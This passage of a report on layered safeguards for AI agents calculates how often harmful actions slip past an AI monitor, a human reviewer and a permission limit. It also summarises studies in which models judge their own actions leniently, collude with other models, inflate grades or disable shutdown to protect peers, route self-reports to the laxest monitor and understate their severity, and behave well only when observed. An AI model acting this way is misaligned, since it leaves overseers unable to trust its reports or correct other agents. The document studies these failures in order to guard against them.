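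In another setting, the models had followed planted instructions and written insecure code, and they were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own work. In the most extreme cases, which involved an agent that leaked confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation and 0 when asked as a follow-up. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving one of the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

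Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias was much stronger when the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and strongest when the model had actually produced it. In the coding experiment, the bias largely disappeared when the model rated another model's work in the same format, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions would therefore miss the bias.

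If the logistics agent were asked to check its own orders in a follow-up question, and its miss rate rose fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5, ten harmful actions a year would take effect instead of two. The fivefold increase was measured on insecure code, and Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks instead of long runs, so it only roughly indicates the danger. Sending each action to the monitor in a new conversation avoids most of the bias, even if the agent and the monitor are the same model. This takes a little more computation, because the monitor can't reuse the agent's processed conversation.

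### Traits that pass through training data

A monitor trained on the agent's output could also acquire a weakness from the agent. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that isn't a properly formatted number and train a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student sometimes picks up the love of cats, although the data never mention an animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire related traits rather than the same trait, so a test for the original trait can miss the change.

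A monitor trained on transcripts from a teacher that tolerates some kind of harm might learn the same tolerance, even if the transcripts were filtered for harmful content. However, the experiments described here used harmless preferences and did not measure whether a monitor's miss rate rose.

The effect also looks fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in small open models with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained the full model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one case, training raised the share of answers naming the wolf as a favorite animal from 9 to 50 percent when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 13 percent with an empty prompt. Cloud and colleagues had also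 found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, whose methods are not public, so it may extend beyond the conditions Nief and colleagues could examine.

On this evidence, subliminal transfer is a reason to avoid training a monitor on the output of the agent it monitors, or to retest the monitor after such training. The evidence doesn't justify adding a particular number to m1. Two models can also share a flaw without subliminal transfer if they inherited it from the same base model.

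### Which kinds of diversity the evidence favors

Rewording the prompt adds the least. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three programs achieved 41 percent of the available gain with one style of prompt and 44 percent with a mixture. Using different programming languages raised the share from 37 to 44 percent, and using different models raised it from 27 to 44 percent. *SynthAVE* likewise found that changing the prompt helped little compared with changing the model family.

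Changing vendors is therefore worthwhile if it costs little, but the benefit ranges from almost nothing in Yang's test to a moderate reduction in *SynthAVE*. Ghanem's list of what models can share helps explain why, including training data, base model, alignment training, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard applied. A different vendor usually changes the alignment training and perhaps the base model. But both vendors may have trained on much of the same public text, and the operator may give both monitors the same prompt and event log.

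The strongest evidence favors changing the method of checking, as Yang did by pairing a judge with fixed rules. That evidence comes mainly from one study, whose author worked on the rules, and the advantage shrank on unfamiliar cases. The operator therefore needs a check that both works differently from the monitor and covers the harms the monitor misses. A rule that compares each fuel order with the receiving unit's tank capacity would do both for oversized deliveries, because it doesn't rely on a model to interpret the order. It would not catch a delivery of the right size sent to the wrong unit. For that, a second AI monitor could be the better purchase, even one from the same vendor.

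## Collusion, selective misbehavior and diffused responsibility

The overlaps described so far can arise without intent, from hard cases or shared training data. But the agent, the monitor and the reviewer can also react to one another. A monitor may pass agent actions it has identified as harmful, an agent may misbehave mostly where the layers are weak, and a reviewer may check less carefully because a monitor is also checking. Testing each layer alone would not detect any of these.

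### The floor that collusion sets

Collusion here means that an AI monitor knowingly lets another AI's harmful action through, which distinguishes it from the unintended leniency that monitors show toward similar models. If c is the share of harmful attempts on which the monitor cooperates, and m is its miss rate on the rest, then

effective miss rate = c + (1 − c) × m

The table uses c = 0.05, with the reviewer and the permission limit unchanged and independent.

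| Monitor's miss rate without collusion | Effective miss rate with c = 0.05 | Harmful actions a year without collusion | Harmful actions a year with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 6.0% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Cutting the miss rate of a monitor that never colludes by a factor of 100 would cut the harm by the same factor. If the monitor colludes on one attempt in twenty, the same improvement cuts the harm only from 2.9 to 1.0, because better detection doesn't stop the attempts it lets through by colluding.

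A second monitor may not lower the floor either. If two monitors collude with the agent on the same 5 percent of attempts and each independently misses 10 percent of the rest, they jointly miss 6.0 percent. If each colluded on an independent 5 percent of attempts, they would jointly miss 2.1 percent. Collusion on the same attempts has the same effect as a fault that disables both monitors at once, so adding copies of the same colluding model can't reduce the joint miss rate below 5 percent. The reviewer and the permission limit can still reduce it because they aren't part of the collusion.

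The effect of collusion also depends on which attempts the monitor lets through. In the earlier breakdown by kind of misbehavior, 20 of the 1,000 attempts were concealed harm, which all three layers were weak against. If the monitor colluded on only those 20, c would be 0.02, but the yearly total would rise from 9.4 to 11.4. The same amount of collusion spread evenly over all the attempts would add about 0.3.

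### Do models cover for one another?

In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to collude. The trained models approved about 91 percent of the misbehavior they reviewed, while the untrained models missed 18 to 25 percent. Because the training created the collusion, this result indicates how bad a colluding monitor could be but not how often one would arise.

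Other experiments have tested whether models protect one another without such training. *Peer preservation in LLMs* replicates work by Potter and colleagues in which a model either graded another agent's work or managed the server that stored the other agent. The grading tasks called for a poor grade, which would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The model also saw a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarized how well the two had worked together. Some models inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other agent to a different server.

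The replication tested five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Models tilted their evaluations in the other agent's favor in every type of relationship, and did so more for trusted partners. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, although those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10.

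This protection went against the models' instructions. In 99 percent of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that contained misbehavior, the model acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. This comes close to meeting the "knowingly" condition in the definition of collusion.

When the replication replaced the other agent with a human employee who faced dismissal, the four models tested protected the human to a similar extent, so loyalty among AIs probably doesn't explain the behavior. The models may be reluctant to cause a severe outcome for a colleague. If so, a logistics monitor whose flag only holds a shipment would have less reason to protect the agent than one whose flag could get the agent shut down. The operator could also withhold any record of how well the monitor and the agent had worked together.

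A test for one way a model protects another agent can miss other ways. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rates for four kinds of protective misbehavior added up to 16.3 percent after the first stage of instruction training and 15.1 percent after the last. Over those stages, the model copied the other agent to safety less often but more often behaved well only when observed.

An agent can also help another by not reporting its misbehavior. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had cheated. The other agents mentioned this in 31.0 percent of their final reports when they had been told that an auditor read the team's chat, and in 29.0 percent when they had not. The rates varied widely among the seven models,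 with the Claude models mentioning the cheating about 87 to 97 percent of the time and the others 0 to 20 percent.

Each agent was assigned its own coding task, so many may have left out a teammate's conduct because it seemed irrelevant. Even so, an operator who expects one agent to report another's misbehavior would get very different results from different models.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a much larger scale, through the unsanctioned message board that Greenblatt and the other investigators examined. huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes three agents asking themselves whether to warn people, but METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents tried. The agents were participants in the same test rather than monitors with a duty to report.

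None of these cases involved an AI monitor that, without special training, knowingly cleared another AI's harmful action during ordinary monitoring. These cases don't provide a value for c, and the 0.05 in the table is invented. A planner can still estimate the effect of collusion. In the logistics example, each percentage point of c adds about 0.18 harmful actions a year, so the monitor would have to cooperate on about 11 percent of attempts to double the baseline of two.

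### Misbehavior that concentrates on hard cases

Even an honest monitor can miss far more than its test results suggest if harmful attempts in service fall on harder cases than those in the test. If w_k is the share of harmful attempts that fall on cases of type k, and θ_k is the monitor's miss rate on that type, then

effective miss rate = w_1 × θ_1 + w_2 × θ_2 + …

In the earlier example of case difficulty, a layer missed 91 percent of the hardest tenth of cases and 1 percent of the rest, for an average of 10 percent. If half of the agent's harmful attempts fall in that hardest tenth, the layer misses 46 percent of them (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.01), even though its ability hasn't changed.

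| Share of attempts on the hardest tenth | Monitor's effective miss rate | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 23.5% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 46% | 9.2 |
| 100% | 91% | 18.2 |

The last column assumes that the reviewer finds these cases no harder than others. If the reviewer also misses 91 percent of them and about 12 percent of the rest, the reviewer's average miss rate is still 20 percent. The yearly count is then 8.4 when the attempts are spread evenly and about 41 when half fall on the hardest tenth.

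An agent can produce this pattern without a strategy. It may overstep mainly when its orders are ambiguous, and Anthropic's auto mode classifier performed worst on ambiguous tasks. An agent that misbehaves deliberately would need to know which cases are hard for the monitor, so one that understands the monitor poorly probably couldn't come close to the result in the last row.

Some evidence suggests that models prefer lenient oversight when they have a choice. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehavior to an AI or human monitor. The misbehavior was following a planted hint, exploiting a supposedly leaked answer or tailoring advice to a user's demographic details. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 percent of the cases that warranted it. When the researchers required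 or rewarded use of the tools, most models strongly favored the AI monitor.

To find out why, Golchin and Wetter split the human monitor into junior, senior and lead reviewers. The junior reviewer received the most reports of the three and the lead almost none. Some models moved most of their reports from the AI monitor to the junior reviewer. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models choose whichever monitor they perceive as least strict.

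Workplace custom could explain part of this, since employees don't usually take minor matters to the most senior person. But of the 478 self-reported cases that a separate AI judge rated as medium or high severity, the models described 474 as low. Whatever the motive, the strictest reviewer would see almost none of the serious cases.

The experiment measured where models report misbehavior, not where they choose to misbehave, so it gives no weights for the formula. It does suggest that an agent shouldn't choose who checks it. Suppose the logistics network has two approval desks, one that misses 5 percent of harmful actions and one that misses 15 percent. If the operator assigns actions to desks at random, the desks miss an average of 10 percent of harmful actions. If the agent can choose and sends 90 percent of its harmful actions to the laxer desk, they miss 14 percent.

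Models also don't always hide misbehavior when they know someone is watching. Ozer and colleagues told all the teams not to discuss their tasks in the team chat. Telling some teams about an auditor doubled the forbidden discussion, although the researchers had expected those teams to obey more often.

### Whether correlations matter against an intelligent opponent

A critic could go further and say that we can learn little from measured correlations about an opponent that can plan. Even if two layers' misses are uncorrelated across a thousand test cases, an intelligent opponent can look for the few actions that get past both instead of choosing at random. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no amount of consumer-grade security software would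 stop a state's hackers, so one highly secure layer would be better.

The objection is correct that, against an opponent that knows the layers perfectly, the joint miss rate is the highest chance any available action has of getting past all of them. The average over a test set can be far lower.

But layers with different weaknesses still limit what the opponent can do. In the earlier example of buried mistakes and misleading explanations, each type got past both the monitor and the reviewer 0.72 percent of the time when the two had opposite weaknesses. An opponent therefore gains nothing by choosing between the types, and about 0.7 harmful actions a year take effect either way. When the monitor and the reviewer shared a weakness, one type got past both 6.5 percent of the time and the other 0.08 percent. An opponent that always chose the easier type would raise the yearly count from 3.3 to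 6.5.

This protection holds only if there is no third type of action that both layers handle badly, and a more capable opponent is more likely to find one. Knowing whether any kind of action defeats every layer is therefore more useful than estimating φ more precisely. OscarD accepts that less correlated layers could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack. A layer that fails to stop an attack may also delay or reveal it.

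One reader objected that safety engineers don't treat layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, because even a good barrier needs a backup. OscarD replied that limited budgets force the choice. For the logistics operator, that probably means paying for at least one layer that would stop a capable agent before adding several weaker ones.

Nuclear security deals with the same difficulty by specifying the opponent. Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that US regulators define the number and capabilities of the attackers a facility must be able to defeat. A single effectiveness percentage for a guard force means little without that definition, because guards who can reliably defeat three attackers may lose to ten. An AI monitor's miss rate likewise needs a description of the agent, including its capabilities and what it knows about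 the layers.

### When more guards mean less security

Adding a layer can also change how carefully the other layers work, and the new layer can itself do harm. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the rush to hire more guards for US nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, partly because a larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. On the logistics network, an extra AI monitor with its own credentials could misuse them. A monitor that can only block actions is safer in this respect, because the worst it can do is let harm through or hold up legitimate shipments.

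Another reason is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its switches were apparently installed upside down, and more than 100 people took part in reviews without catching the error.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. If one successful guard is enough, the force as a whole has effectiveness

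1 − (1 − e)^n

where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each. Two guards are 84 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective and six are useless. Bunn objects that nobody has public data on the strength of the effect, and that small changes to the model remove the collapse. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent.

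Bunn also points out that adding guards can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that a traitor can't act alone.

The logistics operator can calculate how much shirking would cancel the benefit of a second human reviewer. If both reviewers see every action and each independently misses 20 percent of the harmful ones, they jointly miss 4 percent, and 0.4 harmful actions a year take effect instead of 2. If each relaxes and misses 45 percent, they jointly miss about 20 percent, the same as one careful reviewer. Their misses are still uncorrelated, so measuring φ would not reveal the problem. The operator would have to measure each reviewer's miss rate while both are working and know about each other.

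Sagan's remaining concern is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman's example is that drivers with seat belts drive faster. An operator who adds a second monitor from the same vendor roughly halves the number of harmful actions that take effect, from two a year to one. Doubling the agent's workload would bring the number back to two, which may be reasonable if the operator does it knowingly. But an operator who multiplied the miss rates would expect only 0.2 harmful actions a year, and might think it safe to expand the workload tenfold. About ten a year would then take effect.

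*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic guard force to test Sagan's ideas. Infiltration made security decline as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a failure that affected all the guards. The simulation assumed that Sagan's mechanisms exist, so it shows what effects they could have together but does not measure how strong they are in practice.

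### Teams of agents that leave safety to each other

AI agents can also leave a problem for someone else to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. The researchers measured safety by the share of cases the finished software caught.

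With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator can't infer how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from the same team's results on another task.

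On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or fix the problem once they noticed it. Many agents kept to their own part of the program. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, and accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to about 4 points. Diffused responsibility could therefore explain about 84 percent of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The AI model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

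Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to check the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams built software instead of monitoring another agent, so the results don't provide a miss rate for the logistics network. They suggest that an AI monitor might check less carefully if its instructions mention a later human review, so the operator should test the monitor with the instructions it will have in service.

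Unclear responsibility can also leave a kind of harm that no layer checks for. Suppose 50 of the logistics agent's 1,000 harmful actions are shipments that look correct one by one but together leave a depot without fuel. The monitor checks whether each order is authorized, the reviewer checks its quantities and the permission limit checks its destination. If no layer is responsible for checking the depot's overall supply, all 50 take effect. The solo miss rates can still be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, but slightly over 50 harmful actions then take effect each year instead of 2. If the operator made the reviewer responsible for depot supply, with the authority to hold any shipment, and the reviewer caught 80 percent of those cases, the total would fall to about 10.

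## Estimating the residual rate from limited tests

With 200 harmful test actions, the logistics operator can measure the AI monitor's miss rate fairly well. The monitor will miss about 20 of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 15 percent for its true miss rate. The operator can learn very little about the joint miss rate, J, from the same 200 actions. If J is 0.002, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 200 gets past all three layers. If J is 0.0002, that chance is 96 percent, so seeing none get through hardly helps the operator tell which value is right.

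Ordinary operation doesn't make up for limited testing, because a harmful action that every layer misses sets off no alarm. The operator learns of it only if someone later notices its effects, such as missing fuel. People therefore usually calculate small joint miss rates from larger rates that they can measure.

### How many clean tests it takes

If the joint miss rate is J, the chance of n tests without a joint miss is (1 − J)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when J is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no joint misses, the 95 percent upper limit on J is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

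It therefore takes about 1,500 clean tests to show that J is no higher than 0.002, and 3 million to show that it is no higher than one in a million. The tests must also resemble the harmful actions the layers will face in deployment.

In the logistics example, the residual rate is about one in a million. To show that it is below one in a million by watching ordinary traffic, the operator would need 3 million actions, or three years of work, with no harmful action taking effect. Testing only with harmful actions is much quicker, but the operator has to know p, the rate at which the agent attempts them. If p is 0.001, a residual rate of one in a million corresponds to J = 0.001, where J is the fraction of harmful actions that get past every layer. Showing that J is below this level takes 3,000 tests in which none get through.

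A stack can also meet its target and still fail the test. If J is exactly 0.002, 1,500 tests produce three joint misses on average. The table shows what the operator could conclude from different results.

| Joint misses in 1,500 tests | Chance of this result if J = 0.002 | 95% upper limit on J | Upper limit on harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.32% | 3.2 |
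| 2 | 22% | 0.42% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.52% | 5.2 |

For an 80 percent chance of a clean run, J would have to be about 0.00015, some thirteen times better than the target.

Real test sets are often smaller than this. Yang's had 560 dangerous actions. For the fixed rules and one AI judge, the 95 percent interval on the joint miss rate is about 0.5 to 2.6 percent. That includes the rate expected under independence but also rates nearly twice as high, so the test was too small to confirm independence. For two AI judges, the interval is about 3.5 to 7.4 percent, which is far enough above the rate expected under independence to rule independence out.

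When a test finds no joint misses, Yang gives only a lower limit on the number of independent layers the stack is worth. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent and a test of 560 actions finds no joint misses. The rule of three puts J below 0.54 percent, so the stack is worth at least 2.3 independent layers. It could be worth all three, but the test can't show that.

### Testing in stages

The chain rule lets the operator measure J with less human review, because the automatic layers can process many more test actions than a person could. Suppose the operator puts 10,000 harmful actions through the monitor and the permission limit in a copy of the network, where they can do no damage. If those two layers miss independently, about 100 actions get past both. The human reviewer then judges only those 100 and misses 20, so the estimate of J is 20 / 10,000, or 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent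 interval of about 0.12 to 0.31 percent.

This calculation doesn't assume that the reviewer's misses are independent of the other layers' misses. If the monitor and the permission limit tend to miss the same actions, more than 100 actions reach her and the estimate rises.

Testing the reviewer on 100 actions instead of all 10,000 saves the most time when the reviewer works under realistic conditions. In deployment, about one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer who sees only harmful actions will soon start refusing everything. At 2,740 actions a day, mixing the 100 test actions into 100,000 ordinary ones would take about 36 days, while mixing in all 10,000 in the same proportion would take ten years.

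Getting 10,000 useful test actions is harder than running them. If testers write 100 harmful orders and vary the dates and depots to make 10,000, the layers may treat all the variants of an order alike. The test then has closer to 100 independent cases than 10,000, so the interval above is much too narrow.

Labeling errors matter more for J than for a single layer's miss rate. If a test action labeled harmful is really harmless, all the layers should let it through, and the test will record a joint miss. If J is 0.2 percent, mislabeling 1 percent of the test actions would raise the apparent rate to about 1.2 percent. In one of Yang's three sets of examples, an independent annotator disagreed with the original label on 31 of 224 cases, and the final set excludes those cases. Excluding them removes many false joint misses, but it may also remove the ambiguous actions that real layers are most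 likely to miss. The logistics operator could instead have two people examine every apparent joint miss, since there should be few.

### When one unknown affects several layers

Suppose the operator buys two monitors of the same make without knowing how good that make is. Either both miss 1 percent of harmful actions or both miss 19 percent, with equal probability. Each monitor's expected miss rate is 10 percent, so the multiplication rule gives a joint miss rate of 1 percent.

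The expected joint miss rate is higher than the product of the two monitors' average miss rates (1 percent), even if their misses are independent in either case. If both miss 1 percent, they jointly miss 0.01 percent, and if both miss 19 percent, they jointly miss 3.61 percent. The average is 1.81 percent. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for case difficulty gives the same result by adding the variance of the miss rate (0.0081) to the square of its average (0.01). With three such monitors, the expected joint rate is 0.34 percent, more than three times the product of 0.1 percent.

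More testing does not remove variation in difficulty, but a short test can show which make of monitor the operator has. Out of 50 harmful actions, a monitor with a 1 percent miss rate would probably miss none or one, while a monitor with a 19 percent miss rate would miss about nine or ten.

Uncertainty about each layer doesn't raise the expected joint rate if it is independent across layers. If the monitors came from unrelated makers and their quality were independent, the expected joint rate would be 1 percent. An operator should therefore worry most about mistakes that would distort every measurement in the same direction. An unrealistically easy test set would do this, and an agent that recognizes tests could too.

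In the logistics example, suppose the true miss rates of the three layers are equally likely to be all half the measured values or all one and a half times those values. Each layer's average miss rate stays the same, but the yearly count of harmful actions is 0.25 in the favorable case and 6.75 in the unfavorable one, so the operator should expect 3.5 a year instead of 2.

### From an average to the risk in a year

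If harmful actions take effect independently of one another, the baseline average of two a year gives the 86 percent chance, calculated earlier, of at least one in a year. About 27 percent of years have exactly one, the same share have two, and about a third have three or more. To bring the chance of any in a year below 5 percent, the operator would have to cut the average to about 0.05 a year, a fortyfold reduction.

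A shared fault can produce nearly the same average while concentrating the harm in rare years. Suppose the three layers stop every harmful action unless their common authorization server fails. The server has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, and a failure disables all three layers for two weeks. About 38 harmful actions take effect in that time, for an average of 1.9 a year. On average, 19 years in 20 have none, but a failure could leave several depots without fuel in the same two weeks, which is probably harder to recover from than two misrouted shipments every year.

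The operator can learn little about this from its own record. If harmful actions took effect independently, at an average of two a year, ten years without one would be almost impossible. With the shared fault, the chance of ten clean years is 60 percent. The rule of three still applies, but each trial is a year instead of an action, so the operator would need 60 clean years to show that the fault occurs less than once every 20 years.

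A large test has the same weakness if the operator runs it all at once. Testing 1,500 actions in an afternoon while the server is working provides no evidence about what happens when the server fails. The operator can learn more by shutting down the server in a copy of the network and checking whether actions still go ahead.

### Credit for independent layers only

Chemical engineers rarely see enough accidents to measure a joint failure rate, so layer of protection analysis limits which safeguards' failure probabilities an analyst may multiply. A safeguard earns credit as an independent protection layer only if it can prevent the harm by itself, someone can verify that it works, and neither the event that started the incident nor the failure of another credited layer would disable it. The analyst uses each credited layer's failure probability and gives every other safeguard a failure probability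 of 1. For example, if a faulty level sensor lets a tank overfill, an alarm that reads the same sensor gets no credit.

This rule would considerably change the baseline for the logistics network. If the monitor and the reviewer rely on the same event log, the analyst credits only one of them. Crediting the monitor and the permission limit gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 10 harmful actions a year. If the monitor also runs on the same model as the agent, the flaw that causes a harmful action could make the monitor miss it too. The analyst would then credit the reviewer and the permission limit, which gives 0.2 × 0.1, or 20 a year.

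The rule treats partial overlap as complete overlap, so it usually overestimates the risk, which is a reasonable error in a safety decision. In the earlier calculation, a miss correlation of 0.3 between the monitor and the reviewer gave 5.6 harmful actions a year, while an analyst using the rule would plan for 10.

This method is weaker for AI layers because their independence is harder to inspect. An engineer can trace wires and pipes to see what two safeguards have in common, but AI judges from different vendors may run on separate servers and still miss many of the same actions. An analyst who checked only for shared equipment would give both judges full credit. The credit for AI monitors should also depend on a test of how often they miss the same actions.

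### Testing the assembled stack

Tests of individual layers help find the weak one, and the operator can easily repeat a test when one layer changes. But they miss problems that arise when the layers run together. For instance, the monitor may time out under full load, or the reviewer may be less careful after seeing that the monitor has approved an action.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that six assembled safeguards let through attacks on 57 percent of harmful requests, compared with 47 percent estimated from the overlap of failures in separate tests. Estimates from separate tests can also understate false alarms. With a seventh safeguard added, the separate tests suggested that the stack would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests, but it refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards changed the request or the model's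 instructions, so later ones were judging something different from what they had judged in the separate tests.

The experiment used small, older models and attacks on chatbots, so its percentages don't carry over to an agent that moves fuel. But a similar interaction is plausible on the logistics network. If the monitor shortens a long order before passing it to the reviewer, she may not see the line that would have made her refuse it.

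When safeguards are better, a whole-stack test of the same size is less informative. With the seventh safeguard in the experiment, only about 2 percent of attempts succeeded, so 300 attempts were too few to show whether the estimate from separate tests was too low. Repeating a test can also change the conclusion. On a model that resisted most attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether repeated runs without safeguards succeeded on the same requests. The correlation between the first two runs was 0.50, but a third run lowered the average to 0.30 and overturned the tentative conclusion.

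The logistics operator can get both kinds of evidence from one set of actions by recording every layer's decision, even after another layer has blocked the action. The operator can then calculate each layer's solo miss rate, the overlap in misses between each pair of layers, and the joint miss rate. The operator should also test some actions with the network running as it will in service, because letting every layer finish may hide faults in how one layer hands an action to the next.

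### How developers judge the risk now

Published judgments about the safety of frontier models rely much more on argument than on measured joint miss rates. UK AISI wrote in December that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood." GovAI found that developers also leave out most of the figures needed to follow a harmful action from a monitor's flag to a human response.

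Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to the calculation used here. Its section on misalignment assesses whether a model with powerful access inside an organization might misuse that access and cause catastrophic harm. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the report separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across many situations and one that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the product of three terms, which correspond roughly to the probability of the misalignment, its expected harm, and the probability that the harm goes unmitigated.

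Anthropic rates these terms in words. The presence of known misalignment is "high", since Anthropic has seen examples, but the expected harm and the chance that it goes unmitigated are both "low". Ratings like these are hard to multiply. If "low" means 1 to 10 percent, the product of two low terms could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent.

Several of the terms also depend on the same claim by Anthropic, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. If the claim is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage. But if the models do have these capabilities, the misalignment is more likely to exist and the safeguards are less likely to catch it, so several terms rise together, as the two monitors' miss rates did. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations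 that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

Anthropic also argues that, for reversible harms, a misaligned model would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and catching one would probably be enough to stop the harm. This is persuasive if the misses are independent. A monitor that misses 10 percent of attempts would then have a one in ten billion chance of missing ten in a row. But if all ten attempts were of the hardest kind in the earlier example, which a layer misses 91 percent of the time, the layer would miss all ten about 39 percent of the time. On the logistics network, the argument would also hold only if the operator suspended the agent after the first catch, because each harmful shipment does its own damage.

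Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Because their conclusion rests mainly on limited capabilities, it could fail for a more capable model even if every safeguard stayed the same.

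The three METR reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The review is therefore an outside check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it did not test the monitors, so it can't supply a miss rate.

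Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants evaluators to do that kind of testing from inside the developer. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests six claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's models, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment (an AI running inside the company but outside its control), and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

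Evaluators could quantify some of these claims. If they sampled 300 agent sessions at random and found a monitor on every one, they could use the rule of three to estimate that coverage was at least 99 percent, but they could not show that it was complete. If coverage were 99.2 percent, about 9 percent of such samples would contain no unmonitored sessions. Testing detection is harder because evaluators need realistic examples of a rogue deployment, and nobody knows how closely their examples would resemble a real one.

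monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and measures that block actions. Their claims would help an operator estimate the monitor's miss rate, but not the permission limit's, and not how often both fail together.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo's proposal addresses the lack of structured claims but not the lack of settled methods, which affects estimates of the misbehavior rate p as much as estimates of the layers' miss rates.

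### Calculating a range

Given these limits, a range is more honest than a single residual rate. The operator can work one out in six steps.

1. Define a harmful action, and measure p and every miss rate per action, with the same agent, instructions and permissions as in service. If the misses differ sharply between kinds of harm, work out a range for each kind and add them.
2. Multiply the solo miss rates to get the result under full independence. In the example, this is 0.002, or 2 harmful actions a year. Layers that tend to miss different actions could do better, but an operator shouldn't assume this without evidence.
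3. Take the smallest solo miss rate as the result under full dependence, since no more actions can get past all the layers than get past the best one. In the example, this is 0.1, or 100 a year.
4. Look for shared parts, models and information. Treat layers that share them as one layer with the lowest miss rate in the group, and multiply that rate by the rates of the remaining layers. This gives a planning figure between the two ends of the range.
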